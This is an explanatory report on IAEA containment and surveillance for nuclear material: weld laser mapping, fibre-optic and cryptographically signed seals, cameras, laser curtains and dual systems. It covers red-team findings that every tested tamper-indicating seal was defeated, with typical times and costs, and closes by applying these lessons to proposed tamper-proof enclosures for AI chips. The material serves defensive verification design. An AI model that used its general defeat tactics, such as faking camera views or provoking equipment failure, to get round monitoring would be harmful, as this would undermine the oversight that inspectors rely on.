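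Cost can also rule out a method. Refalo, of the Westinghouse Savannah River Company, describes a facility that first planned to examine closure welds with digital radiography and tomography, which make X-ray images of the interior. The plan was too expensive because the facility would have needed two of these systems and a way to show tampering with them. The simpler proposal was a laser sensor that would map only the weld's surface.

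### Laser Mapping for Containment Verification

The IAEA now has a system of this type, called Laser Mapping for Containment Verification (LMCV). When plant staff weld a container shut, the molten metal sets in ripples that differ from one weld to the next. As the container enters service, an inspector scans the closure weld with a laser and stores a high-resolution map. At a later visit, she scans the weld again and compares the two maps. If they match, the container is the same one and nobody has cut and remade the weld.

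Papers from the Joint Research Centre explain how such a comparison can work. The scanner projects a line of laser light across the weld and moves along it, measuring the surface height at each point. An inspector cannot hold the scanner in exactly the same position on every visit, so the software first corrects for misalignment. It then reduces these measurements to a few curves, such as the weld's width and height at each point along its length. *Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology* (2007) calls these curves the weld's "fingerprint". The software can match a short piece of the fingerprint with the stored whole, so the inspector can scan any stretch of the weld without knowing its position.

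A map of the closure weld does not cover the wall. Busboom and colleagues proposed scanning the whole flask, with points about 0.5 mm apart on the wall and 0.05 mm apart on the welds. The wall alone would need 4 million points per square metre, so they proposed rescanning only random parts at later visits.

Random checks work well for the weld, because anyone who removes the lid has to cut the weld all the way round and would leave signs on every stretch. They work less well for the wall, because an inspector who rescans a random tenth of it has only about a one in ten chance of covering a small hole. After ten visits, with a new random tenth each time, her chance of having found the hole is still about 65 per cent. This matters less on a spent-fuel cask, since thick walls and intense radiation make drilling slow and dangerous.

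Busboom and colleagues tested their method by tampering with samples. In one example they cut a weld and re-welded it. In another they cut a hole in the surface, welded the piece back and ground the joint smooth. They detected both. *Container Weld Identification using Portable Laser Scanners* (2015) reports a later test on hundreds of welds with no false positives or false negatives. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the system's developers, and the sample is small compared with the number of containers in storage. If the software had correctly recognised 300 welds out of 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean 20 false alarms in each round of inspections of 2,000 containers.

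The test also showed only that the software can tell ordinary welds apart, not whether a skilled forger could copy a particular weld. *A Laser Range Imaging System for Verifying the Identity and Integrity of Closure Welds* assumes an answer to that question.

### Spent fuel in Canada and Romania

Canada has a strong incentive to use the system. *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada* (Gao and Desta, 2016) reports that the country's power reactors had used more than 2.5 million fuel bundles since the 1960s. The bundles spend 7 to 10 years in water pools before workers move them to dry storage. By 2016 Canada had over 2,000 dry storage containers of one type alone, and the number was growing every week.

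Inspectors secured these containers with metal cap seals and Cobra seals, which have a fibre-optic cable instead of a wire. Gao, of the Canadian nuclear regulator, and Desta, of the IAEA, considered fitting and checking so many seals unsustainable in the longer term. At the previous section's estimate of 12 minutes per seal, staff in Vienna would need 400 hours to examine one metal seal from each of 2,000 containers. Gao and Desta therefore expected LMCV to replace the metal seals on these containers, so that inspectors could scan the welds on site instead of sending metal seals back.

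The change took years. In June 2016 the IAEA already described LMCV as its newest seal technology in use. In 2024 its inspectors used the system to verify spent-fuel casks in Canada and continued to test it at a storage facility in Romania. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that LMCV was available for verification, but did not say how many casks had been scanned or how many scans had failed to match.

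The scan also has to fit into the plant's routine. A safety assessment by the electricity company Ontario Power Generation (OPG) lists the steps for preparing a storage container. Workers weld the lid, inspect the weld, dry the inside, fill it with helium, weld the drain port shut, test for leaks and touch up the paint. The container then receives its safeguards seals. To cover every opening, an inspector would have to consider the drain port as well as the lid. She should also make her reference scan after the painting, because a coat of paint could hide some of the fine detail the scanner records.

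### What maintenance costs

Smartt and Gastelum compare enclosures by cost, size, power and ease of inspection. Plant staff also need to reach the contents for repairs. The table shows what an authorised opening would involve for each type of enclosure, judging by how each type works.

| Type of enclosure | What the opening uses up | What the inspector needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coated box with a sealed door | The door seal | A new seal and a check of the contents |
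| Shrink wrap | The whole wrap | New wrap, a new photograph and a check of the contents |
| Colour-changing filling | The filling, once air gets in | A new device and a check of the contents |
| Fibre or conductive layer | Nothing, if staff use a monitored door | A log that matches the declared work |
| Laser-scanned weld | The weld and its fingerprint | A new weld, a new reference scan and a fresh measurement |

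A scanned weld suits a spent-fuel cask, which nobody plans to open, but would be a poor choice for a cabinet whose fans need regular replacement. Staff can use the door of a coated box without damaging the coating, but they need the inspector's agreement to drill a hole for a new cable or repaint a rusty panel.

Electronic monitoring makes access easiest. The IAEA allows operators and national authorities to open and close some of its electronic seals themselves. The seal records the time and duration of each opening, and inspectors compare the record with the work the operator declared. However, the record doesn't show what anyone did while the box was open. If staff open a cabinet once a week, the log contains 52 legitimate openings a year, and someone could tamper with the contents during any of them. Unless a camera or an inspector watched the work, inspectors have to check the contents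 again, and the enclosure has saved them little effort.

Designers can reduce how often a protected enclosure is opened by putting the parts that wear out in a separate compartment. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System, a seal with a three-year battery life, has two compartments. According to Sandia's slides, the inner one holds all the security-sensitive components, and the outer one holds the batteries and connectors. A technician can therefore change a battery without opening the inner compartment.

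## What watches the item between inspections?

If a metal cap seal is intact, an inspector can conclude that nobody has opened the canister since her last visit, but a broken seal doesn't show when someone opened it. Electronic seals record the time of opening, and cameras can show who was there and what they moved. Both need power and produce data that the inspector has to protect as carefully as the item itself.

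### Light in a loop

The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), which the IAEA began introducing in 2006, uses a fibre-optic cable instead of a wire. The inspector passes the cable through the lid and body of the container and plugs both ends into the seal. As Richter explains, a laser sends short light pulses into one end, and a sensor checks that they come out at the other. If a pulse goes missing, the seal's processor logs an opening with the date and time, and it logs a closing when the light returns. Staff can open and close the loop by hand as often as needed.

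The EOSS's predecessor, VACOSS, sent a light pulse through its cable every 250 milliseconds, so anyone who unplugged the cable had at most that long to restore the light path. To detect an attacker shining a lamp into the sensor, the EOSS also checks for light when its laser is off. Its cable has a much thinner core than the type used with ordinary lamps, which makes it harder to join a bypass precisely enough.

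The EOSS keeps one log of openings and closings, another of user actions, and a third of its own condition, including battery use and temperature extremes. It records refused network requests in the user log because they may be signs of an attack. Log size used to be a limitation. According to Sandia's slides, VACOSS could store only ten events from the loop. If each opening and each closing counted as an event, a cabinet opened once a week would fill that memory in five weeks. In its 1998 requirements, the IAEA asked for room for 1,000 events.

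The seal monitors its temperature because some memory chips keep their contents for a long time without power when they are very cold. A thief could in theory freeze the seal, disconnect the battery and read out its secret keys, so the EOSS erases its keys when the temperature drops too far. This makes it tamper-responsive as well as tamper-evident, like the flexHEG enclosure for AI chips.

An inspector can read up to 32 of these seals from one laptop over a cable up to a kilometre long, so she doesn't have to walk along a row of radioactive casks. Inspectors can also query the seals remotely, and the IAEA links the seals to its cameras. But electronic seals are a minority. Around 2006 the IAEA used some 2,000 a year, compared with about 30,000 passive seals.

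Their main advantage is that the host's staff can operate them. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) gives the example of Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel. Someone would have to seal transport casks before they left the encapsulation plant and remove the seals at the repository, roughly every day for several decades. Sending an inspector each time would be onerous for the IAEA.

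Richter describes plants where the operator seals spent-fuel casks in front of a camera connected to the seal. This partly solves the problem of routine maintenance, because the pictures show what staff did while the seal's loop was open, provided nobody blocked the view.

### From shared keys to public keys

The inspector also has to know that nobody has rewritten the log. The EOSS protects its data with Triple DES, an older encryption method in which both sides hold the same secret key. The seal uses the key to calculate a code from each record, and the inspector's computer repeats the calculation and compares the results.

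With this method, anyone who can check a record can also forge one. That matters little if only the IAEA reads the seal. But in the European Union, the European Commission inspects the same plants, and a national authority may also want to read the seal. If they all hold the key, any of them could have forged an entry. If only the IAEA holds it, a state accused of opening a container can reply that the IAEA invented the entry, and no outsider can tell who is right.

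Asymmetric cryptography solves this by using two keys. The seal holds a private key and signs each record with it. The matching public key can only check signatures, so the IAEA can give it to anyone, including the host.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signing method, shows how this is possible. Suppose the seal's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The seal first reduces a log entry to a number, say 4. To sign it, the seal raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the entry. If someone had altered the entry so that it reduced to 5, the check would still give 4, and the mismatch would expose the change.

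To sign the altered entry, the forger would need the private key, which he could work out by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. But nobody has a practical way to factor the numbers of 600 or more digits that real systems use.

The IAEA's new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), is named after this kind of cryptography. By mid-2025 it had started to replace the EOSS and was in use at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA, which finished designing a wireless version in 2024. The 1998 requirements already favored private and public keys. One likely reason for the delay is that asymmetric methods need more computing, which is a drawback in a small device that must run for years on a battery.

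The IAEA has also tried to use the same approach across its other instruments. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Schwier, 2014) describes a small cryptographic device for this purpose. Instruments would sign their data with standard public-key methods, and certified, tamper-protected hardware would hold the private keys. Established standards help when parties distrust each other, because each can have its own experts examine the method.

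A valid signature shows only that a record came from a device holding the private key. The inspector still has to make sure that this device is the one she installed, for example by noting its public key when she attaches it. A signature also doesn't stop someone from deleting a record or presenting an old one as new. Sandia's training slides give the example of the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which casino guards watch a recording instead of the live picture. If the seal numbers its events and includes the time in what it signs, the inspector can detect a deleted record by the gap in the numbers and a reused one by its old date.

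### How often a camera has to take a picture

The IAEA had about 60 camera systems by early 1976, mostly film cameras. Richter recalls that some inspectors had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs, with mixed results. By 2003 the IAEA maintained about 800 cameras at 170 sites and was finishing the switch to digital cameras.

These cameras take still pictures at intervals. The interval has to be much shorter than the least time anyone would need to remove an item. Any movement should also appear in at least two pictures, so the inspector can see which way the item went. If a crane needs at least six minutes to carry a cask across the camera's field of view, a picture every three minutes will show the cask at least twice. That makes 480 pictures a day and 43,200 in 90 days, about as many as the memory card in one of the IAEA's earlier digital cameras could hold (40,000 to 50,000).

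Shorter intervals also drain the battery faster. The camera needs a battery because the host supplies the electricity and could otherwise stop the camera by switching off the power. The DCM 14, the camera module that the IAEA used for most of the 2000s, could run without mains power for ten days at one picture every ten minutes, or for one day at one picture every minute. Both work out to 1,440 pictures, so at three-minute intervals the battery would have lasted three days. For short jobs, or places without mains power, the IAEA had a portable model that could run for up to 100 days on its batteries.

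The camera can record when something happens instead of at fixed intervals. Its software can compare each picture with the last and keep only those that show a change. A radiation detector or the opening of an electronic seal can also trigger it. Richter reports that triggering can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, which could reduce the 43,200 pictures in the example to about 2,160.

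The saving comes with a risk, because a camera that records only when a trigger fires will miss a thief who avoids the trigger. If the camera records everything and software picks out the changes later, the inspector has more data to store and transport, but she can check the full recording when she has doubts, and a software error does not destroy the evidence.

Cameras work best in places where little happens, such as a storage pond where staff rarely move fuel. Two or more cameras usually cover the whole area. In a busy hall, many innocent movements look like a removal, and the inspector has to match each one with the operator's records. An AI data centre where technicians replace parts every day would be more like the busy hall.

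Besides signing each picture, the camera can encrypt it so outsiders can't see it. Richter mentions an electronic seal at the Savannah River site in the United States that signs its radio messages but doesn't encrypt them, so an eavesdropper could read them but not alter them unnoticed.

Neither protects against a photograph held in front of the lens. When Richter wrote, around 2008, the IAEA was developing an attachment to counter this trick by measuring distances with a laser. A photograph half a metre from the camera would be detected because the far wall of a storeroom should be several metres away.

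### Sending the data to Vienna

Inspectors can collect the pictures on their next visit, or the camera can send them to the IAEA over a telephone line, a satellite link or the internet. Remote transmission saves journeys and lets staff in Vienna notice that a camera is failing before the next inspection. Without it, a camera failure the day after a visit could mean losing three months of pictures. In the year to mid-2025 the IAEA approved routine remote transmission from light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It also relies on remote data where inspectors have trouble reaching a site, as in Ukraine.

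Cost was once an obstacle. Some sites paid $10,000 a month for their connection, according to Sandia's slides, which recommend encrypted links over the ordinary internet instead. Data volume was also an obstacle, which is another reason for cameras to compress pictures and discard those that show no change.

Because the pictures are already signed, the IAEA can forward them through commercial computers. The camera also keeps a copy on the card in its housing, so no pictures are lost if a cable fails. Local contractors can therefore repair this part of the system, and the IAEA makes fewer visits that interrupt the plant's work.

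Hosts have reason to be wary of a live link, because an outsider watching a plutonium store could learn when guards are absent or when a shipment is due to leave. The IAEA's systems can therefore hold each picture for an agreed period before sending it. Messages about the equipment's condition, such as the temperature in the housing or the state of its switch, can go out immediately because they reveal little about the plant. The delay slows detection by the same amount, so a one-week delay would give a cheating host a week's start. The operator wants to be sure that nobody can shorten the delay without its consent.

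The IAEA would also like to update software and fix faults from Vienna. This would give outsiders remote access to a computer on the operator's premises. Richter thinks operators will allow this only if the IAEA can satisfy their security concerns.

### Who looks at the pictures

A picture is useful only if someone examines it. At one second per picture, an inspector would need 12 hours to review the 43,200 pictures from a single camera in the example, and 36 minutes to review 2,160.

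Engineers have tried for decades to shorten the review of surveillance footage. Around 1981 Sandia built a scanner that projected surveillance film and copied only the changed scenes to a video disc. It worked well for quiet rooms, but in busy ones so many scenes changed that the disc often filled up and the review stopped. Later software let inspectors mark the parts of the picture that mattered, such as a door or the path of a crane, and ignored changes elsewhere.

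The latest software is trained to recognise objects such as casks, so it can ignore a worker walking past or a lamp being switched on, which software that only looks for changes would flag. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software of this kind at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA describes the time saved as substantial. The European Commission is supporting a tool that will add a second method of detecting objects to complement the IAEA's.

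If the program flags an innocent picture, the inspector looks at it and moves on, but if it misses a cask, she may never see the picture. Its designers have few pictures of real thefts, so they train it mainly on ordinary movements of ordinary containers. Someone who moved the material in an unfamiliar container, or hid the cask under a tarpaulin, might get past the software more easily than past an attentive person, though no one stays attentive through 12 hours of pictures.

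The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and that people have to validate its output. It suggests testing whether general models that handle both pictures and text can detect unexpected movements, since these models need few labelled examples. It also recommends experimenting with artificial training data while checking how well the results hold up in real facilities.

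### One curtain round many casks

Sealing 100 casks individually takes at least 100 seals, and inspectors have to check each one. The Laser Curtain for Containment monitors the whole area instead. This type of laser scanner sweeps its beam across a plane and measures the distance to whatever it hits. If a person or a crane hook crosses the plane, the distance changes and the system registers an intrusion. If nothing has crossed the curtain, inspectors can treat every cask behind it as undisturbed.

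Between 1977 and 1986 the IAEA worked on an earlier laser system for spent-fuel pools. It scanned a layer just above the water, so that nobody could lift out a fuel assembly without crossing the beam. The IAEA authorised the modern laser curtain for use worldwide in 2023, according to its 2024 report. By the end of 2024 it had installed the curtain at five facilities in four states, including a new one in Finland, and had finished a field test at a spent-fuel store in Germany. Engineers were working on a third version, with new hardware and software.

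The curtain saves a lot of work, but it is less precise than a set of seals. A broken seal raises doubt about one cask, while an unexplained crossing of the curtain raises doubt about all 100, because the intruder could have gone to any of them. A power failure would also put all 100 in doubt, whereas metal seals need no power. A curtain therefore suits a store that people seldom enter. It would be close to useless in a room where staff work every day, unless another device recorded what they did.

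### Two devices that fail for different reasons

Every device described so far can produce an inconclusive result, for example when a battery runs out, a lamp fails and the pictures go dark, or a forklift crushes a seal. Such a result matters most for welded casks of spent fuel, which an inspector may be unable to measure again.

For such cases the IAEA uses dual containment and surveillance, in which two devices protect the same item independently and have no common way of failing or being defeated. The pair is typically a seal and a camera, but it can also be two seals of different types. The IAEA typically deploys Cobra seals with metal cap seals to improve reliability. In the year to mid-2025 it approved a dual system for a dry store in Brazil.

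The table sets out what follows from each combination of results for a cask with a seal and a camera.

| Seal | Camera | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Complete, no unexplained movement | Accept the old measurement |
| Intact | Gap in the pictures | Rely on the seal and repair the camera |
| Damaged, cause unclear | Complete, no unexplained movement | Rely on the pictures and replace the seal |
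| Damaged, cause unclear | Gap in the pictures | Measure again, if possible |
| Signs of deliberate opening | Any result | Investigate, whatever the camera shows |

The benefit depends on the two devices failing independently. If each device has a 2 per cent chance of an inconclusive result in a given year and the failures are independent, both fail in the same year for only 0.04 per cent of casks, or one in 2,500. If a quarter of each device's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a flood, both fail for about 0.5 per cent of casks, roughly 13 times as often. Two cameras of the same model on the same power supply would therefore add much less protection than a camera and a copper seal.

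A host who intends to cheat can also exploit the rule in the table's second row. If inspectors always accept an intact seal when the camera has failed, he can make the camera fail and then has to defeat only the seal. The camera still helps, because the inspector will notice the failure, and the host can't cause failures often without attracting suspicion. Inspectors therefore have to record equipment failures at each site as well as inspection results, and investigate repeated failures, such as a camera that keeps losing power.

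### What 99.9 per cent availability means

The IAEA states that its digital surveillance, electronic seals and unattended measuring systems exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to 30 June 2025. The previous year, they met the 99.9 per cent target. The agency attributes these results to redundancy, modular designs and preventive maintenance.

The IAEA defines availability as one minus the number of system failures divided by the total number of times its systems were used, rather than as the share of time for which they work. At 99.9 per cent, one use in a thousand ends in a failure. A camera that stopped for an hour and one that stopped for two months would presumably each count as one failure, so the figure does not measure how long the gaps were. Redundancy also affects the count, because a broken part need not cause a system failure if another part takes over.

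The average can also hide a problem at a single site. Five failures in 5,000 uses give a success rate of 99.9 per cent wherever they occur. Failures spread across five countries would suggest ordinary wear, while five in one storeroom might justify an investigation.

Above all, the figure measures how often equipment works without breaking down, not how well it withstands an adversary. If someone opened an electronic seal's loop without interrupting the light, or placed a convincing photograph in front of a camera, the equipment would keep working normally and the IAEA would count the use as successful. A high figure does help indirectly, because when breakdowns are rare, a host can't easily pass off sabotage as one.

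The IAEA also has a check that does not depend on its seals or cameras. Richter notes that it periodically remeasures a small random sample of the material under seal or surveillance, even when nothing looks wrong. If a canister turned out to be short of plutonium despite an intact seal and pictures that showed nothing suspicious, inspectors would know that someone had found a way past both.

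## How well do seals hold up when experts try to defeat them?

A vulnerability assessment aims to find a seal's weaknesses before the IAEA learns of them by remeasuring a canister and finding plutonium missing. Experts play the part of a cheating host, try to open the seal and close it again without the inspector noticing, and then suggest improvements. The best-known assessments come from the Vulnerability Assessment Team, which Roger Johnston headed at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory, both in the United States.

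### How the team worked

*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) lists an artist, a former car-body repairer and an industrial psychologist among the team members, along with physicists and technicians. Johnston wanted tinkerers, cynics and people who enjoy finding loopholes, because an assessor has to worry about many possible attacks when a cheat needs only one that works.

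The team first asked the staff who handled a seal how they really used it, since managers and manufacturers often had an incomplete picture. The members then played with the seal, collected ideas for attacks without criticising any, developed the most promising ones and worked out countermeasures. The last four of the team's twelve steps were to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously, and then test the countermeasures just as rigorously. Sponsors rarely paid for these steps, which were expensive and tended to make security managers uncomfortable.

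Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, counted an attack on a seal as successful if it reliably fooled the inspection procedure that the seal's users followed. Tearing off a seal does not count, because the inspector will see that it is gone. If the team knew of no users, it used the manufacturer's procedure or devised one that it considered typical. Each result therefore applies to a seal and a particular inspection procedure, and a more thorough inspection might have caught the same attack.

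Vulnerability assessments differ from durability tests like those that Sandia ran on the Puck. For a nuclear store at Mayak in Russia, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested how well candidate seals, including the Cobra seal and a metal cap seal with the IAEA's scratches inside, withstood their environment. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a separate vulnerability assessment, but PNNL's report leaves out the results of that assessment. Los Alamos had also announced that its team would not single out commercial products or freely explain how to defeat them. The published figures are totals, so they do not show how any particular IAEA model fared.

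### Every seal failed

In 1995 Johnston, Anthony Garcia and Kevin Grace published the first broad study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*. They examined 79 seals that need no electric power, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79.

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) extended the work to 94 designs and demonstrated 132 successful attacks. A well-practised person working alone needed 4.3 minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to just over two hours. Equipment cost an average of $56 per attack. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, and again no seal held.

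By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 attacks. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, and for half of the seals it took 43 seconds or less. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5, and repeating the attack on another seal of the same design typically cost 9 cents. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of the attack, though becoming good at it often took much longer. The earlier average of 4.3 minutes covered all the attacks, not just the fastest on each seal, so the lower figure does not mean that seals got worse.

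Argonne National Laboratory's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012) gives a total of well over 1,000 devices, systems and programmes. That figure includes locks, voting machines and medical devices, so it is not a count of defeated seals.

Many of the seals were commercial products for uses such as freight and utility meters. Of the 94 designs in the earlier study, 28 were adhesive tapes, and only five were fibre-optic or electronic. But Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) write in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that they had also defeated at least 20 seals then used for nuclear applications somewhere in the world, though not necessarily by the IAEA.

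### What a higher price buys

Johnston found a correlation of only 0.10 between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it, even though prices varied by a factor of 10,000. Price therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in time. On average, each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds. At that rate, a Cobra seal, at about $100, would take about 30 seconds longer to defeat than a metal cap seal with a dollar's worth of material, though an average over hundreds of attacks is a poor guide to any one pair of seals.

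This kind of correlation gives great weight to the most expensive seals, so it could hide a relation between price and defeat time among the cheap ones. Johnston and Garcia partly answer this objection in their study of 94 seals. Among seals that cost less than a dollar, they found no average difference in defeat time between the cheaper and the more expensive ones.

Johnston and colleagues found that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. Johnston and Garcia blame overconfidence in high technology, which can lead designers to neglect simple physical attacks. These attacks often require no understanding of the electronics or the encryption. Even if an electronic seal signs its log with strong cryptography, it still depends on a physical part to detect that someone has opened the container.

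The time needed to defeat a seal is a poor measure of its value for nuclear safeguards. A thief in a freight yard may have only a minute or two, so a seal that takes an hour to defeat will probably stop him. A state that owns the storeroom may have three months between inspections, and even the slowest of the 132 attacks took only 125 minutes. The IAEA needs to know how likely its inspector is to notice the tampering, and the team's totals do not give that probability.

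### How the team knew that an attack had worked

Johnston is open about the evidence, which varies considerably in strength:

| Evidence that the attack worked | Share of the 393 attacks |
|---|---|
| Users or inspectors missed it in a rigorous blind or double-blind test | 7% |
| Users or inspectors missed it in an informal examination | 7% |
| They watched a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% |
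| A briefing was enough to convince the users | 30% |
| The team relied on its own judgement, with no user available | 34% |

In about 55 cases, people who used or inspected the seals looked at attacked ones and did not notice the tampering. The other 338 or so cases rest on opinion, although the team had plenty of experience and the users had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own seals. Johnston also thinks an attack that is simple, quick and cheap does not need a highly realistic test.

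The tests that did take place may have made inspectors look better than they are. Johnston and Garcia note in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that managers often sent their best inspectors, who were on high alert and did not follow their usual routine. Such inspectors will catch more attacks than they would at work, but they will also raise more false alarms. A fair test has to count both missed attacks and false alarms, and Johnston's summary of the 393 attacks gives no rate for either.

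The Los Alamos team also graded its defeats by how close an inspection they could survive. Defeats with the lowest grade pass only the usual inspection. Those with higher grades survive an unusually careful look at the outside, then an examination of the opened seal, and finally state-of-the-art forensic analysis. About 15 per cent of the 289 attacks received the highest grade because the team could not identify any method that would reveal them. A sufficiently thorough laboratory examination should therefore expose the other 85 per cent.

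Tampering that goes unnoticed at a glance in a freight yard would not be enough to defeat the metal cap seal, because staff in Vienna open and examine it.

### Small changes and trained inspectors

Johnston estimates that 60 per cent of the attacks have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and that another 27 per cent have feasible ones that take more effort or money. He offers no practical remedy for the remaining 13 per cent, or about 51 attacks.

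Simple countermeasures may be minor modifications to the seal, but more often they are changes in how people fit and check it. In Johnston's view, defeating a seal mainly means fooling a person, even if the inspector uses an automated reader. Inspectors therefore need to understand their seal's weaknesses and look for the most likely attacks. He recommends training them with many samples of attacked seals.

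Johnston and colleagues write that users almost never make the simple changes that could greatly improve a seal. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are alarmed to see a seal defeated, relax when they hear there is an easy fix, and then never apply it. A fix may also create a new weakness, and sponsors rarely commission a second assessment to check for one.

The 60 per cent figure deserves the same caution as the defeats. Sponsors were least willing to fund the last of the twelve steps, rigorous testing of countermeasures, so the estimate probably rests mostly on the team's judgement of what would help.

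### Evidence that an intruder cannot restore

Johnston thinks conventional seals share a basic flaw. A seal has to preserve the sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, and until then the intruder can try to hide or erase it, or fit a counterfeit seal. His team built about two dozen prototypes that instead hold secret information from the day the inspector attaches them, and erase it as soon as someone opens the container. The team calls this "anti-evidence".

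One prototype seal, the Time Trap, contains less than $8 worth of parts. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and a number valid only for that minute, then erases all its future numbers. Suppose a host opens a canister on 3 February and the inspector opens it on 1 May. She expects to see the time she opened it and the matching number, which her headquarters can check. The seal erased that number in February, so the host does not know it, and even a perfect copy of the hardware would not help him.

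The principle is attractive, but the people who declared conventional seals flawed also designed the Time Trap, and Johnston believes that experts will always be able to defeat any seal. Independent assessors would have to attack the Time Trap as persistently as his team attacked the other 244 seals.

### In a country under safeguards

A laboratory defeat shows that an attack exists, but not how likely a state would be to succeed with it. Some differences between the laboratory and the field favour the host and others the inspector:

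| Condition | In the team's tests | In a state under safeguards | Who benefits in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's means | One person with simple tools | National laboratories and large budgets | Host |
| Time to prepare | Limited by the sponsor's budget | As long as inspectors use that type of seal | Host |
| Seals to practise on | Often a single sample, which the team had to return undamaged | Possibly many copies | Host |
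| The inspector | On high alert, often one of the best | Checking many seals on a routine visit | Host |
| Other measures | Mostly the seal and its inspection procedure alone | Cameras, a second seal, random remeasurement | Inspector |
| Next inspection | Expected | Possibly at short notice | Inspector |
| Price of a mistake | A spoiled seal | An investigation, perhaps a diplomatic crisis | Inspector |

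Johnston and colleagues stress that treaty monitoring differs from ordinary security work because the suspected cheat owns the building and the inspectors are outside for much of the time. Sometimes inspectors are only allowed to watch while the host's staff fit or remove the seals, and few if any seals are designed for the possibility that the person fitting them wants them to fail. The 2005 paper also criticises the IAEA for doing little or no background checking of its staff, including those who process and interpret inspection data. A state that recruited one of them might not need to defeat the seal.

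The inspector's advantages are harder to measure. A host that defeats the seal still has to get past the other safeguards, and a mistake could expose it. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time would be a clear success in a laboratory, but a government that wants to keep its good standing might consider a 10 per cent chance of exposure far too high.

Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, wrote that most seals of the time appeared highly vulnerable to simple, rapid attacks, but that better seals or better use of them could change this. He has since warned against concluding that seals are useless, noting that people buy locks and safes even though few believe these give absolute protection. He finds it strange that the same people either deny that anyone can defeat a seal or want to give up seals altogether.

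The figures for 244 seals date from 2006, before the IAEA developed its new electronic seal, the AUAS, or the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which it describes as more secure than its predecessor. They therefore do not show how well either new seal would hold up against the same team.

### Assessors who join the design team

The IAEA now requires new seals to pass a vulnerability assessment, among other conditions, before it authorises them for safeguards use (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010, *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*). If the assessors see only the finished design, a negative result can waste years of development and a good deal of member states' money, and the IAEA may never deploy the seal.

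In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested that assessors should work with designers as early as possible. The IAEA's VOID-3, an improved adhesive label seal, was developed this way. Early assessment makes development slower and more expensive, but it lets designers fix weaknesses while changes are still easy. Johnston and Garcia add that designers are more likely to listen to assessors on their own team than to outsiders they regard as the enemy.

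However, someone who has spent two years helping design a seal may find it harder to see its faults, or to report them. A second group that did not work on the design could make the final assessment.

In Johnston's view, a seal cannot "pass" a vulnerability assessment. He considers an assessment that finds no weaknesses worthless, because every seal has some. The IAEA's demand for a positive result can be reconciled with this view if a positive result means only that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable for a particular use, and if the IAEA revisits that judgement as attackers learn more.

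Changing the type of seal periodically limits what attackers can learn, and the IAEA has done this more often with its electronic seals than with its metal cap seal. *Next Generation Adhesive Seal* (Warren, Benz and colleagues, 2022) describes an adhesive seal newer than VOID-3, which PNNL developed with the label manufacturer CCL Design for possible use in treaty monitoring.

### How the AI proposals use these results

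FlexHEG is a proposed guarantee processor and enclosure for AI chips. Its designers, Petrie and Aarne, cite the 2002 Los Alamos study and acknowledge that some older techniques, such as Cold War seals, may not be secure. They argue that it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being detected, and they recommend combining several kinds of protection.

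In the 2002 study, expensive, high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones, so their description of the problem as one of old seals is too narrow.

The argument from large numbers depends on the risk of discovery, because defeating many seals may take little work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed servers and the host knows an attack that takes 43 seconds. Defeating all the seals would take about 119 hours of work, or three eight-hour days for a team of five, and at 9 cents per seal the materials would cost $900. Opening the servers and altering the hardware would take far longer, so the seals would add little to the labour. The protection has to come from cameras, employees who talk, and signs that an inspector can find. If attacks leave such signs even occasionally, tampering with thousands of servers is dangerous for the host. If the attack is among the 15 per cent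 of attacks for which the Los Alamos team knew no means of detection, checking more seals will not help.

Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably break the best enclosures available today, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. When they wrote, four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but researchers had broken an older IBM device, and the manufacturers publish little about their defences. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions of flexHEG may have to compromise on security.

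Some features of flexHEG resemble the Los Alamos team's own remedies. An enclosure that destroys its signing key when someone breaks in relies on anti-evidence, since the intruder cannot put the key back. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator could regularly send a signal that all is well. An intruder can block an ordinary alarm, but if this signal stopped, inspectors would investigate. Johnston and colleagues had proposed the same principle for nuclear transport under the name "Town Crier".

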